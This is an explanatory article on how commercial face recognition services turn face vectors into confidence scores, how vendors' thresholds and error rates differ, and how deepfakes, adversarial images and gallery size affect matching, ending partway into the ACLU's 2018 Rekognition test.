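# Confidence Thresholds and Abstention in Commercial Face Recognition under Adversarial and Deepfake Inputs

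## How a face recognition service reaches a match or no match

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to judge whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks to check a new customer's selfie against an identity card, and airports to board passengers. Many organisations rent the software from cloud companies, through services such as Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure Face API. The customer submits a photograph, called the probe, and the service returns a match score, which measures how alike two faces are. Amazon calls this score "similarity" and Microsoft calls it "confidence". If the score reaches a set value, called the threshold, the comparison counts as a match. If no score is high enough, the service returns no match or no name, which researchers call abstention.

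### From photograph to score

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, describes four steps inside Rekognition. The software locates the face in the image, then crops the head and aligns it so that every face is upright. A machine learning model converts the cropped picture into a face vector, a long list of numbers that engineers also call a template, an embedding or a feature vector. Finally, the service compares this vector with the vector of another face and returns the score.

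The model that converts faces to vectors is typically a neural network, and it contains no list of people. Developers train it on photographs labelled by identity until it can extract identity-related information from faces in general, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study of 189 mostly commercial algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most of the people it processes in use were not in its training photographs. Enrolling someone therefore means storing one more vector, without retraining the network. The set of enrolled faces is called the gallery, and Amazon's contains only vectors, not photographs.

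Ideally, two photographs of the same person would give nearly the same vector regardless of lighting, pose, expression or glasses, and photographs of different people would give very different vectors. AWS acknowledges that these two aims conflict. A system sensitive enough to detect the tiny differences between identical twins will also react to changes in appearance caused by make-up.

Most algorithms that work on such vectors compare them by cosine similarity, according to Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

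cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when both vectors point the same way.

Günther and colleagues worked with vectors of 4,096 entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the enrolled face has the vector a = (2, 1, 2) and a new photograph of the same person has b = (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. A stranger's photograph with the vector c = (2, −2, 1) also has length 3, but its products with a add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44. Doubling every entry of b would leave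 the 0.89 unchanged, because the similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

Each vendor then converts the result to its own scale. AWS does not name its comparison function or its conversion. If a vendor simply multiplied by 100, the same-person photograph would score 89 and the stranger's 44. A threshold of 80 would classify both correctly, but a threshold of 90 would reject the same-person photograph.

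Face recognition services do not score every photograph. According to AWS's documentation, *CompareFaces* returns an error when it detects no face in one of the two images, and customers can turn on a filter that discards faces too blurred or too sharply turned to use. In NIST's tests, if a photograph yields no vector, the comparison gets a similarity of zero and counts as a non-match.

### Verification, identification and celebrity recognition

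Verification, or 1:1 comparison, checks the probe against one claimed identity. Azure returns a yes or no and a confidence score; the sample response in Microsoft's *Verify Face To Face* is "true" with a confidence of 0.8. Amazon sorts the faces it finds in the second image into two lists. Faces at or above the threshold are matches, each with a similarity score. The rest are unmatched and have a position and a quality reading but no similarity score, so a customer cannot tell whether a face fell just short of the threshold or far below it without repeating the request at a lower threshold.

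In identification, or 1:N search, the service compares the probe with everyone in a gallery that the customer has to build. It usually returns a list of candidates ranked by score. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, gives an example in which Addis scores 0.82, Bob 0.44 and Christophe 0.38. The result is Addis at a threshold of 0.5 and "person not found" at 0.9. Microsoft's *Identify From Person Group* documentation specifies an empty list when no one is found.

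An operator can also set the threshold to zero, as investigators do when a human examiner will review the results. The system itself then never abstains, and every search returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even when the person is not in the gallery.

Celebrity recognition is identification against a gallery that the vendor supplies, so the customer sends only a picture. The request described in AWS's *recognize-celebrities* has no field for a threshold. For each face, the service either returns a name, links and a "match confidence", or lists the face as unrecognised. In AWS's sample output, four faces get names, with match confidences of 97 or 100, and a fifth is unrecognised. The fifth entry also has a "confidence" of 99.999, but this measures only the likelihood that the box contains a face.

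A face recognition service must use some internal cut-off to decide whether to name a face. The lowest score at which it returns a name is its reporting floor. Customers can discard names that score too low for their purpose, but they cannot see names that scored below the floor.

### Two kinds of error

A comparison can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. Verification and identification each have a pair of error rates for these mistakes, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes how testers count them. The table applies the method to invented figures for a threshold of 80 and a gallery of 30 people.

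| Trials | Number | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different people | 10,000 | 10 accepted | False match rate (FMR): 0.1% |
| Pairs of the same person | 10,000 | 200 rejected | False non-match rate (FNMR): 2% |
| Searches for people not enrolled | 1,000 | 30 return someone | False positive identification rate (FPIR): 3% |
| Searches for enrolled people | 1,000 | 23 miss them | False negative identification rate (FNIR): 2.3% |

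FPIR exceeds FMR because a search compares a stranger with many people, and each comparison could produce a false match. If the 30 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. With 1,000 people in the gallery, it would be 63% at the same threshold. Real search software does more than run separate comparisons, but its FPIR is still higher than its FMR.

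Suppose that in 20 of the 23 misses the right person scored below 80, and in the other three a different enrolled person scored higher and the service returned only the top name. Under NIST's formula all 23 are false negatives, and none count toward FPIR because the person searched for was enrolled. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* counts matching an enrolled person to the wrong name as a false positive. A vendor's "false positives" and NIST's FPIR can therefore cover different events.

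Verification error rates are calculated from two sets of scores, which NIST calls "genuine" for same-person pairs and "imposter" for different-person pairs. The false non-match rate (FNMR) at a threshold T is the share of genuine scores below T, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of imposter scores at or above T. Imposter scores cluster at the low end of the scale and genuine scores at the high end, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold classifies every pair correctly. Relatives and lookalikes raise some imposter scores, while ageing, bad light and awkward poses lower some genuine scores.

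Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In the invented test, raising it from 80 to 90 might cut the number of strangers accepted from 10 to 1 and increase the number of same-person pairs rejected from 200 to 600. At 70, the service might accept 100 strangers and reject only 80 same-person pairs. Microsoft notes that at its maximum threshold of 1 every error is a false negative, and that at 0 any probe matches any enrolled face.

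The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) fall together only if better photographs or a better algorithm move the scores of same-person and different-person pairs further apart. Grother, Ngan and Watson show this with two photographs of John Lennon taken some years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair a score that 48% of different-person pairs would reach. One that the French company Idemia submitted in 2021 gave a score that fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach. They report a similar improvement for the developer Rank One Computing, whose FNMR at an FMR of one in a million fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023.

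The distributions of similarity scores also depend on whose faces are compared. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differ between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, and most systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone.

### Pictures made to mislead

NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* points out that these error rates assume people present themselves honestly. An FMR of one in a million describes how often an ordinary stranger passes. It doesn't estimate how often someone with an altered picture passes, because neither set of scores came from such pictures.

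A deepfake is a face image or video made or altered with a generative model, which is software trained on many existing images to produce new ones. A face swap puts one person's face on another's head, reenactment makes a real person's face follow another person's expressions and speech, and blending merges two faces into one that resembles both. Recognition software treats the result like any other photograph. If a swap reproduces the chosen person's features well, its vector lies close to the vectors of that person's real photographs and the score is high. The comparison has worked as designed, because the two faces do look alike, but it is a mistake to conclude that the person was in front of the camera. A separate tool, the liveness check, tests for that. Microsoft describes it as classifying a face as live or spoof.

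An attacker makes an adversarial image by slightly altering the pixels of a real photograph to make a model misread it. The changes exploit how a network turns pixels into numbers, and a human viewer may not notice them. Attackers usually have to compute the changes on a different network because they cannot inspect the vendor's. In the worked example, the photograph would still plainly show the enrolled person, but its vector might change from (1, 2, 2) to (2, −2, 1), which would lower the score from 89 to 44. A deepfake, by contrast, changes whom the picture appears to show.

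Evasion is an attack that stops a system from recognising a person by pushing a genuine score below the threshold. NIST gives the example of a person who is refused a visa and applies again under a different name. If the search fails, that person may get the visa. A poor enough photograph can have the same effect without any computation. For checks like this visa search, Grother and colleagues recommend investigating a photograph that yields no vector as though it had raised an alarm. A high threshold helps the evader, and so does abstention.

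Impersonation gets one person accepted as another by raising an imposter score to or above the threshold, so a high threshold makes it harder. The number of useful targets depends on the task. Someone breaking into a bank account must pass for its owner, whereas a stowaway at a boarding gate that searches a gallery of passengers can pass for anyone on the flight.

This difference affects how researchers count successful attacks. A targeted attack succeeds only if the service returns one identity chosen in advance. "Non-targeted" has two meanings in the literature, and abstention is a success under one and a failure under the other.

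In studies of deepfakes against recognition services, a non-targeted attack succeeds if the service returns any enrolled identity, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns the intended one. If a celebrity recognition service identifies a deepfake of actor A as actor B, the attack has succeeded as a non-targeted attack but failed as a targeted one. If the service returns no name, the attack has failed by either definition.

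In the adversarial literature, a non-targeted attack succeeds if the service does not return the true identity. If an attacker submits a real photograph of actor A with small computed changes, the attack succeeds whether the service names actor B or returns no name. A service that abstained on every doubtful picture would score very well against non-targeted deepfakes and very badly against non-targeted adversarial images.

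## What a confidence score means

In the earlier worked example, the scores of 89 and 44 are cosine similarities multiplied by 100. A vendor may use any other conversion, as long as a higher cosine always gives a higher score. The candidates keep their order, and the customer has the same trade-off between accepting strangers and rejecting genuine users. But the scores change, so a threshold that works well with one vendor may be far too strict or too loose with another.

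### How similarity becomes a score

The table converts the two cosines from that example in three invented ways. The first multiplies by 100. The second applies a steep S-shaped curve, 100/(1 + e^(−20(c − 0.6))), where c is the cosine, which pushes most scores close to 0 or 100. The third adds 0.1 for each tenfold drop in how often two strangers reach that cosine. The assumed rates are one pair of strangers in 100 for a cosine of 4/9 and one in 10 million for 8/9.

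| Pair | Cosine | Times 100 | S-shaped curve | Rarity among strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 8/9 (0.89) | 89 | 99.7 | 0.7 |
| Strangers | 4/9 (0.44) | 44 | 4.3 | 0.2 |

A customer who required a score of at least 90 would reject the genuine pair on the first scale and accept it on the second. On the third scale, 0.7 is a very strong result, although it sounds mediocre.

Amazon's scores look most like the S-shaped curve. AWS's *Metrics for evaluating an identity verification solution* reports Rekognition's scores for 204 same-person pairs of photographs and 1,020 different-person pairs. Half of the same-person pairs scored above 99.1, and half of the different-person pairs scored below 0.84. The two groups still overlapped, with one different-person pair scoring 87.4 and one same-person pair scoring 0.28.

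Points on such a scale do not all have the same value. When the engineers raised the threshold from 80 to 85, the number of genuine pairs rejected went from 22 to 23. When they raised it from 98 to 99, the number went from 75 to 99. A single point near the top cost 24 times as many genuine matches as five points lower down. (The post misprints the percentages: 22 of 204 is 10.8%, not 0.1%.)

### The same number at different vendors

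Customers can compare two confidence scales only by their error rates, and some vendors publish more of these than others. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* describes a similarity score from 0 to 100, and customers decide what counts as a match. It quotes error rates that iBeta, a testing laboratory, measured on sharp, well-lit photographs at a threshold of 95.

Alibaba Cloud sells an identity-checking service called ZOLOZ. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Face Compare (for SaaS)*, the vendor sets the threshold itself and tells customers what share of strangers will pass, but not what the threshold is. Rekognition customers, by contrast, know the threshold but have to measure that share themselves.

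The Chinese service Face++ returns reference thresholds with each score. A developer's tutorial, *人脸识别(二)调用face++api实现人脸对比* ("Face recognition, part 2: calling the Face++ API to compare faces"), reproduces a 2017 response in which a pair of faces scored 67.485. That score met the threshold Face++ supplied for one false match in 1,000, but not the threshold for one in 10,000.

Kairos, another face recognition vendor, publishes rough guidance instead. It puts the risk of misidentifying a face at one in 10 for a threshold of 0.50 and one in a million for 0.999.

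| Service | Scale | Default threshold | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 0 to 100 | 80 | At 95, about 1 stranger in 830,000 for the worst of iBeta's six demographic groups |
| Azure Face | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 at 0.5 |
| Face++ | 0 to 100 | Supplied with each result | 1 in 1,000 at 62.3; 1 in 10,000 at 69.1; 1 in 100,000 at 74.0 (2017 response) |
| Kairos | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 1 in 10 at 0.50; 1 in a million at 0.999 |
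| ZOLOZ | 0 to 100 | Set by the vendor | 1 in 100,000 at the default |

Azure and Kairos both use a scale from 0 to 1, but a threshold of 0.5 lets through one stranger in 100,000 at Azure and, if Kairos means a false match rate, one in 10 at Kairos. Kairos's wording is vague and might refer to something else, such as the share of returned names that are wrong, which would make the two numbers even harder to compare.

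SAFR's face recognition software, which can unlock doors, reports match scores that can exceed 100%. According to SAFR's *How do I interpret the % match*, a score of 100% or more is a certain match, and anything below 82% is a different face. An operator used to other software could easily take 80% for a probable match. When a customer changes the threshold, the meaning of the similarity score also changes, according to SAFR's *How to adjust recognition thresholds through REST APIs*. Unlike the other thresholds, SAFR's admits more strangers as it increases, with the false match rate rising from about one in 10,000 at 0.45 to about 58 in 10,000 at 0.84.

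### Azure's threshold table

Microsoft is unusually open about its scale. It lists a false positive rate for each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, for one version of its software, called recognition_03. The rate is one in 10 at 0.1, one in 100 at 0.2, one in 1,000 at 0.3, and so on down to one in a billion at 0.9. A single formula produces all nine rows, where t is the threshold:

FMR = 10^(−10t)

At t = 0.7, for example, the formula gives 10^(−7), or one in 10 million. Taking logarithms gives log₁₀(FMR) = −10t, a straight line, so the table is log-linear. Raising t by 0.1 divides the number of strangers accepted by ten, and raising it by 0.05 divides the number by about three. A customer who can tolerate one false match in 50,000 would set t = log₁₀(50,000)/10, or about 0.47, if the line holds between the listed points.

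Not every scale has this shape. In the 2017 response from Face++, lowering the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raised the threshold by 6.8 points, and the next tenfold reduction raised it by 4.9.

Microsoft calls its rates "expected theoretical", bases them on a dataset it does not name, and says they may vary in real life. It does not explain "theoretical". Microsoft probably designed the scale so that each 0.1 would stand for a factor of ten, and the table shows that design. Test results would be unlikely to fall on an exact power of ten nine times in a row.

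A customer could check only the first few rows. Among 10,000 pairs of strangers, the formula predicts one match at 0.4 and probably none at 0.5. To be 95% confident that the false match rate at 0.9 is below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion independent comparisons with no false matches.

Actual false match rates can differ greatly from the designed rates. Grother and colleagues found that rates often differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, which is equivalent to 0.1 to 0.2 or more on Azure's confidence scale. A customer who sets a threshold of 0.6 and expects one false match in a million might get one in 10,000 for some group of users.

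The rates are also per comparison. If a customer searches a gallery of 25,000 people at Azure's default threshold of 0.5, and the comparisons are independent, about 22% of searches for people who are not in the gallery would return a false match.

The table also does not cover pairs of photographs of the same person. Two services could have identical values in all nine rows even if one gave genuine users a score of 0.9 and the other gave them 0.6.

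### Microsoft's conflicting explanations

Microsoft warns customers in its transparency note for the Face API, as of June 2026, that the confidence score is not the percentage likelihood that two faces match, and that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance.

Microsoft describes the score differently for Face Check, a product that runs on the same API. Face Check compares a live selfie with the photograph in a digital credential, such as an employee ID, so that a company can confirm who is asking for a password reset. In January 2026, Microsoft's *Using Face Check with Verified ID* still called the confidence score a "probability percentage" and "the likelihood" that the credential's photograph matches the person in the selfie. That wording may be old, because the page also still labelled the product a preview, although Patel (2024) had announced its general release for Microsoft in August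 2024. But in September 2026 Microsoft was still advertising "a percent confidence score that the faces match", which also suggests a probability.

Microsoft gives a third explanation in the FAQ for the credential system. It says the chance that the person in the selfie is not the rightful owner is one in 10 million at a score of 70% and one in a billion at 90%. Azure's table lists the same rates for 0.7 and 0.9, so Face Check evidently uses the same scale.

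Microsoft's sample response for Face Check has a score of 86.3, and its meaning depends on which explanation is used. As a probability, it would leave about a one in seven chance that someone else is holding the phone. On the scale in Azure's table, about one stranger in 430 million would score that high.

The transparency note is right that the score is not a probability. If it were, the default Face Check threshold of 70 would let in people with a 30% chance of being someone else, a risk companies would not accept for password resets. Azure's table gives the share of strangers who reach a given score. The FAQ uses the same figures but wrongly presents them as the share of people reaching that score who are strangers, which also depends on how many strangers try.

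Other vendors are no more consistent. Face++'s *Face Comparing (1:1)* calls the score the probability that two faces belong to the same person, but elsewhere Face++ recommends treating it as a measure specific to one model. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes a similarity score as a measure of how likely two faces are to belong to the same person, but cautions that even 99% does not guarantee a match.

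### From a score to the chance of a match

Working out the chance that a match is right takes two further quantities. One is how likely the match was before anyone compared the faces. The other is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often photographs of the same person produce such a score than photographs of strangers do. Bayes' rule combines them, with chances written as odds:

odds after the comparison = odds before it × likelihood ratio

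Suppose a score is 10,000 times more likely when two images show the same person than when they show different people, which is a likelihood ratio of 10,000. An investigator searches a gallery of 25,000 faces, and the person in the picture has a one in 10 chance of being enrolled. Before the search, the chance that any one enrolled face is the right one is 1/10 divided by 25,000, or one in 250,000. Multiplying by 10,000 gives odds of 0.04 to 1, a probability of about 4%. With a likelihood ratio of a million, the probability would be 80%.

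At a bank, the customer claims one identity. Perhaps 999 in 1,000 people who log in are who they claim to be, so the odds that the claim is true are 999 to 1 before the comparison. The same score raises them to almost 10 million to 1.

Counting cases gives the same answer. In the next table, the assumed rates of reaching the score are half for same-person comparisons and one in 20,000 for different-person comparisons, so the ratio is again 10,000.

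| | Gallery search | Bank log-in |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 searches of 25,000 faces | 1,000,000 log-ins |
| Same-person comparisons | 100 | 999,000 |
| Of these, reaching the score | 50 | 499,500 |
| Comparisons with strangers | About 25 million | 1,000 |
| Of these, reaching the score | About 1,250 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a match is right | About 4% | More than 99.9999% |

The investigator's problem is the sheer number of strangers.

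Kairos illustrates this with an everyday example. Someone who sees a man resembling their friend Greg in Greg's living room will conclude that he is Greg, even if he also looks a lot like Johnny Depp. Face recognition software compares only the two faces, so the customer has to consider context such as location.

Bayes' rule also shows when Microsoft's FAQ would be correct. Suppose a threshold accepts one stranger in 10 million and every genuine user. If half of all attempts come from impostors, one accepted person in 10 million is an impostor, which matches the FAQ. At the bank, where one attempt in 1,000 comes from an impostor, one accepted person in 10 billion is an impostor. In the investigator's gallery, about one returned match in 40 would be wrong.

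These calculations assume that the impostors are ordinary strangers. If every impostor at the bank instead used a deepfake that reached the score as often as the real customer does, the likelihood ratio would be 1. The probability that an accepted user is genuine would be 99.9%, the same as before the comparison, so the score would add no information.

A high similarity score can cause harm when people mistake it for a probability. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that Florida police arrested Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, after face recognition software returned a 93 percent similarity score. Dillon had never been to Jacksonville Beach, the city whose police were investigating, and lived more than 300 miles away, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). That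 distance lowered the odds that he was the suspect before any comparison was made, and it is impossible to tell how much a score of 93 should raise those odds without knowing how the software's scale works.

The complaint also alleges that the false match tainted a photo array, a set of pictures that police show to a witness. A search returns an enrolled person who looks like the suspect, so a witness may well choose that person because of the same resemblance. The witness's choice is therefore not independent evidence that the match is correct.

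### Why stored thresholds go stale

Many customers choose a threshold once and write it into their software, but the same threshold can correspond to a different false match rate after the vendor replaces the model. Tencent Cloud's *CompareFace* gives a clear published example, listing the scores that correspond to three false match rates for two versions of the company's software.

| False match rate | Score in version 2.0 | Score in version 3.0 |
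|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 60 |

Both versions use ten points for each factor of ten, the same slope as Azure's table, but the newer scale sits 30 points lower. If the pattern continues beyond the listed rows, a customer who moved to version 3.0 but kept the threshold of 80 that Tencent suggested for version 2.0 would admit only one stranger in 10 million and turn away many genuine users. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a threshold of 50, correct for version 3.0, would admit about one stranger in 10 under version 2.0.

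Since April 2020, Tencent has used version 3.0 when a request doesn't specify a version, except for accounts that had already used the service, which get version 2.0. Two customers can therefore send identical requests and receive scores on different scales.

Azure offers four recognition models, published between 2017 and 2021. Microsoft's *Specify a face recognition model* tells developers that a threshold for one model is not meant for another and may not produce the same results. The published table applies only to the third model, but Microsoft recommends the fourth, and the API uses the first by default.

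Galleries give some protection against unexpected model changes. An Azure gallery keeps the model it started with, and the service refuses to compare faces processed by different models. On Amazon, a new gallery gets the latest model, according to AWS's *Managing face collections, faces, and users*. An existing gallery keeps its old version, and the customer must build a new one to upgrade, according to an answer on AWS's community forum, *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*. The stored threshold for an existing gallery therefore keeps its meaning, but the model gets older.

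Amazon's face verification uses no gallery that would fix the model version, and the request format AWS documents has no field for specifying the version. AWS warns customers of "performance drift", in which changes to the service or to the kind of images they submit may lead to different outputs, and advises them to retest periodically.

Scores can also change without any change to the model. Microsoft notes that a low score may reflect a poor image rather than a difference between two people. Face++ advises asking for a new photograph in such cases before suspecting fraud, and lists new cameras among the reasons to retest a threshold.

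Two tests of Rekognition suggest that its error rate at a given threshold depends heavily on the photographs. At a threshold of 95, the false non-match rate on iBeta's clean photographs was at most 0.03% in any demographic group, while AWS's sample test rejected 51 of 204 genuine pairs, or 25%. The tests may also have used different versions of the service, so image quality may not explain the whole gap.

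Some vendors set different thresholds for different countries. In *Face Comparison Threshold*, the identity-checking company Advance.AI lists a general default of 70, but 64 for Bangladesh and 55 for Nigeria, to balance pass rates against false rejections. The lower thresholds are reasonable if two photographs of the same person tend to score lower in those countries, whether because of the photographs or the model. They will also accept more pairs of different people, unless those pairs score lower there by a similar amount.

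## How the threshold is chosen

Face recognition services usually come with a default threshold. According to AWS, Amazon's CompareFaces returns only faces that score 80 or more unless the customer sets the SimilarityThreshold parameter to another number from 0 to 100. Azure's default is 0.5, which Microsoft considers a suitable balance for many identity checks, and customers can choose any value between 0 and 1.

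Customers have less control over the threshold in celebrity recognition because they cannot see names that score below the vendor's minimum. AWS designed its version to accept more false positives because a higher minimum would leave more actors in wigs and heavy make-up unidentified. AWS warns customers not to use the feature for public safety.

Vendors that offer a threshold parameter treat setting it as the customer's responsibility. AWS stresses that the customer's software, by applying a threshold, or a person decides whether two faces match, and that Rekognition itself does not. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, likewise told GCN, a magazine for US government technology staff, that end users must always set the threshold appropriately. *Face Recognition*, Grother's slides for a 2026 talk, describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement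 a policy.

Some owners have to follow someone else's policy. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for the online services of US federal agencies, limit how often a face comparison may match two different people and how often it may fail to match the same person. A company that checks identities for those agencies has to find a threshold that satisfies both limits.

### Measuring the errors

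Amazon and Microsoft both advise customers to collect pairs of photographs that represent their own use, label each pair as the same person or different people, and test thresholds until the errors are acceptable. Amazon explains why with two hypothetical applications in which people enrol with a passport-style photograph. One unlocks a phone using a sharp, well-lit selfie, and the other opens a building using a dimmer, blurrier picture from a doorway camera. The same software would probably have different error rates in the two applications.

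Suppose 1,000 employees each supply an enrolment photograph and a doorway photograph. Comparing every doorway photograph with every enrolment photograph gives 1,000 genuine pairs and 999,000 pairs of different people. On Rekognition, the tester must set the threshold to 0, since the service returns no score for faces below it. For each possible threshold, the tester calculates the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR) and plots both. Grother's slides put the FMR on a logarithmic scale because the rates that matter in practice are so small that a linear scale would squeeze them together at one end.

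A trial of this size measures the FNMR only roughly. If the service rejects 10 of the 1,000 genuine pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. The 999,000 other pairs give a less precise FMR than 999,000 independent pairs would, because they come from only 1,000 people, each of whom appears in almost 2,000 pairs. One employee whose face resembles many others could noticeably raise the FMR.

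Labelling mistakes matter most among the highest-scoring pairs. According to Grother, when a pair of supposedly different people scores as high as a genuine pair, the usual reason is that one person has two identities in the database or that the two people are twins or siblings. If the tester wants to accept only one stranger in a million, the highest-scoring of the 999,000 pairs effectively determines the threshold, and that pair may be one employee whom the personnel office entered twice.

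### From error rates to a threshold

The simplest rule is to decide what FMR is acceptable and use the lowest threshold that achieves it. Security systems are usually set for a low FMR, because a genuine user who fails can often try again or prove their identity another way. For a banking app, Microsoft recommends a high threshold and a fallback, such as sending an access code to the customer's phone.

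An owner who can put a price on each kind of error can instead look for the threshold with the lowest expected cost per attempt:

C(T) = p × c_FM × FMR(T) + (1 − p) × c_FNM × FNMR(T)

Here p is the share of attempts that come from impostors, c_FM is the cost of accepting an impostor, and c_FNM is the cost of rejecting a genuine user. The invented test from earlier had FMRs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% at thresholds of 70, 80 and 90, and FNMRs of 0.8%, 2% and 6%. Suppose a bank loses $5,000 for each impostor it accepts and $2 for each customer it rejects, who then needs an access code. If one attempt in 1,000 comes from an impostor, 100,000 attempts cost the bank the following amounts at each threshold.

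| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Customers rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 799 | $6,598 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 1,998 | $4,496 |
| 90 | 0.01 | 5,994 | $12,038 |

The bank should choose 80, which costs about 4.5 cents per log-in. If a fraud ring raised the impostors' share to one attempt in 20, a threshold of 80 would cost $28,800 and a threshold of 90 would cost $13,900. The higher threshold becomes cheaper when about one attempt in 57 comes from an impostor. A bank can therefore have good reason to change its threshold even when its software, cameras and customers stay the same.

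The formula needs a dollar cost for each kind of error, and few owners can put one on a wrongful arrest or a pensioner's week without access to a bank account. This is one reason to fix the FMR instead. The FMR is also measured on ordinary strangers, not people using deepfakes. If 30 of the original 100 impostors had deepfakes good enough to pass at a threshold of 80, the bank would lose $150,000 to them, compared with $500 in the table.

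The threshold can be lower when a person reviews the results, because the reviewer can discard false matches. Microsoft gives the example of an app that finds photographs of its user, who can ignore pictures of other people. Grother told GCN that a threshold of practically zero can work when investigators have time to examine every candidate, as they did when the suspect in a 2018 newspaper shooting in Maryland would not give his name. A high threshold is necessary when there are too many searches, or too few staff, to examine every candidate.

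Grother illustrates the two policies with a search that returns eight candidates, scoring from 3.142 down to 0.016. With no threshold, reviewers see all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, they see only the top one, and the software discards the runner-up, which scored 2.998. At 1,000 searches a day, showing all eight would give reviewers 8,000 faces to compare. Microsoft warns that weak matches from a low threshold can make reviewers slower and less accurate.

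### Checking the threshold again

A threshold that works on average may work badly for some groups. Grother's slides include a test of an Innovatrics algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, with a single global threshold. The nominal FMR was one in 33,000. The measured rate was about one in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland, but about one in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana, or 21 times the nominal rate.

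NIST's guidelines require one fixed threshold and rule out separate thresholds for each group, so an owner who finds such a gap would have to raise the threshold for everyone to reduce the affected group's false matches. Bringing the rate for the Ghanaian pairs down to one in 10,000 would mean cutting their false matches by a factor of about 6.5. On a scale like Azure's, that would take an increase of about 0.08, if this group's scores follow the same pattern as everyone else's. All users would then face more false rejections.

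Poor image quality can also make a carefully chosen threshold unreliable. Poor photographs usually lower the scores of genuine pairs, but some raise the scores of pairs of different people. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 pixels by 24 scored high against a different person, and in another test both error rates rose as heads turned away from the camera. Filtering out such images before comparing them is better than raising the threshold, but Amazon leaves the CompareFaces quality filter off by default.

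Finally, a fixed threshold rejects more enrolled people as a gallery ages, because the score of a genuine pair tends to fall as the years between the two photographs increase. The effect is worst for people who enrolled when young. An algorithm that the face search company Clearview AI submitted to NIST in 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose enrolled photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Taking new photographs is a better solution than lowering the threshold, which would admit more strangers of every age.

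### Larger galleries need higher thresholds

In a search, the threshold also has to suit the number of people in the gallery. If the comparisons are independent, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for a gallery of N people is:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

At Azure's default threshold of 0.5, the FMR is one in 100,000, so a search of a 25,000-person gallery has a 22% chance of falsely matching someone who is not enrolled. If 1,000 people who are not enrolled walk past the camera each day, the system will wrongly identify about 220 of them.

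The owner can work backwards from a target FPIR to a threshold. When the target is small, the required FMR is approximately the FPIR divided by N. Holding false positives to one search in 1,000 with 25,000 people enrolled requires an FMR of 0.001/25,000, or one in 25 million. On Azure's scale, where each 0.1 increase in the threshold reduces the FMR tenfold, that corresponds to a threshold of log₁₀(25,000,000)/10, or about 0.74.

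| People in gallery | Searches for strangers that return someone at 0.5 | Threshold needed for 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.60 |
| 25,000 | 22% | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% | 0.90 |

Each doubling of the gallery adds about 0.03 to the threshold. A company that sets its threshold at 1,000 employees and never changes it will have about 25 times as many false alarms at 25,000.

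A higher threshold also misses more enrolled people, so a smaller gallery is often preferable. Microsoft suggests, for example, searching only among passengers with tickets for a particular flight. Cutting the gallery from 25,000 people to 250 lowers the necessary threshold from 0.74 to 0.54.

The formula assumes that every comparison has the same, independent chance of a false match. Real comparisons do not, and according to Grother's slides, the FMR varies between subjects. Suppose one visitor in ten has an ordinary face, or belongs to a group the algorithm handles badly, and so has an FMR of one in 20,000. If the average is still one in 100,000, the other visitors must have an FMR of about one in 180,000. The system would return someone in 19% of searches, slightly fewer than the 22% the formula predicts, but it would misidentify 71% of the first group and only 13% of everyone else.

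Grother reports that when NIST set a search threshold to produce false positives in 0.2% of searches, the rate for East Asian women reached one in 16, about 30 times the intended rate.

### The dispute over Amazon's default

A well-known dispute over face recognition thresholds began in July 2018, when Jacob Snow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, described the group's test of Amazon's Rekognition. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) explains that the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default threshold of 80. The service matched 28 members with photographs of other people. The test cost $12.33. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, independently verified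 the results, according to BuzzFeed News.

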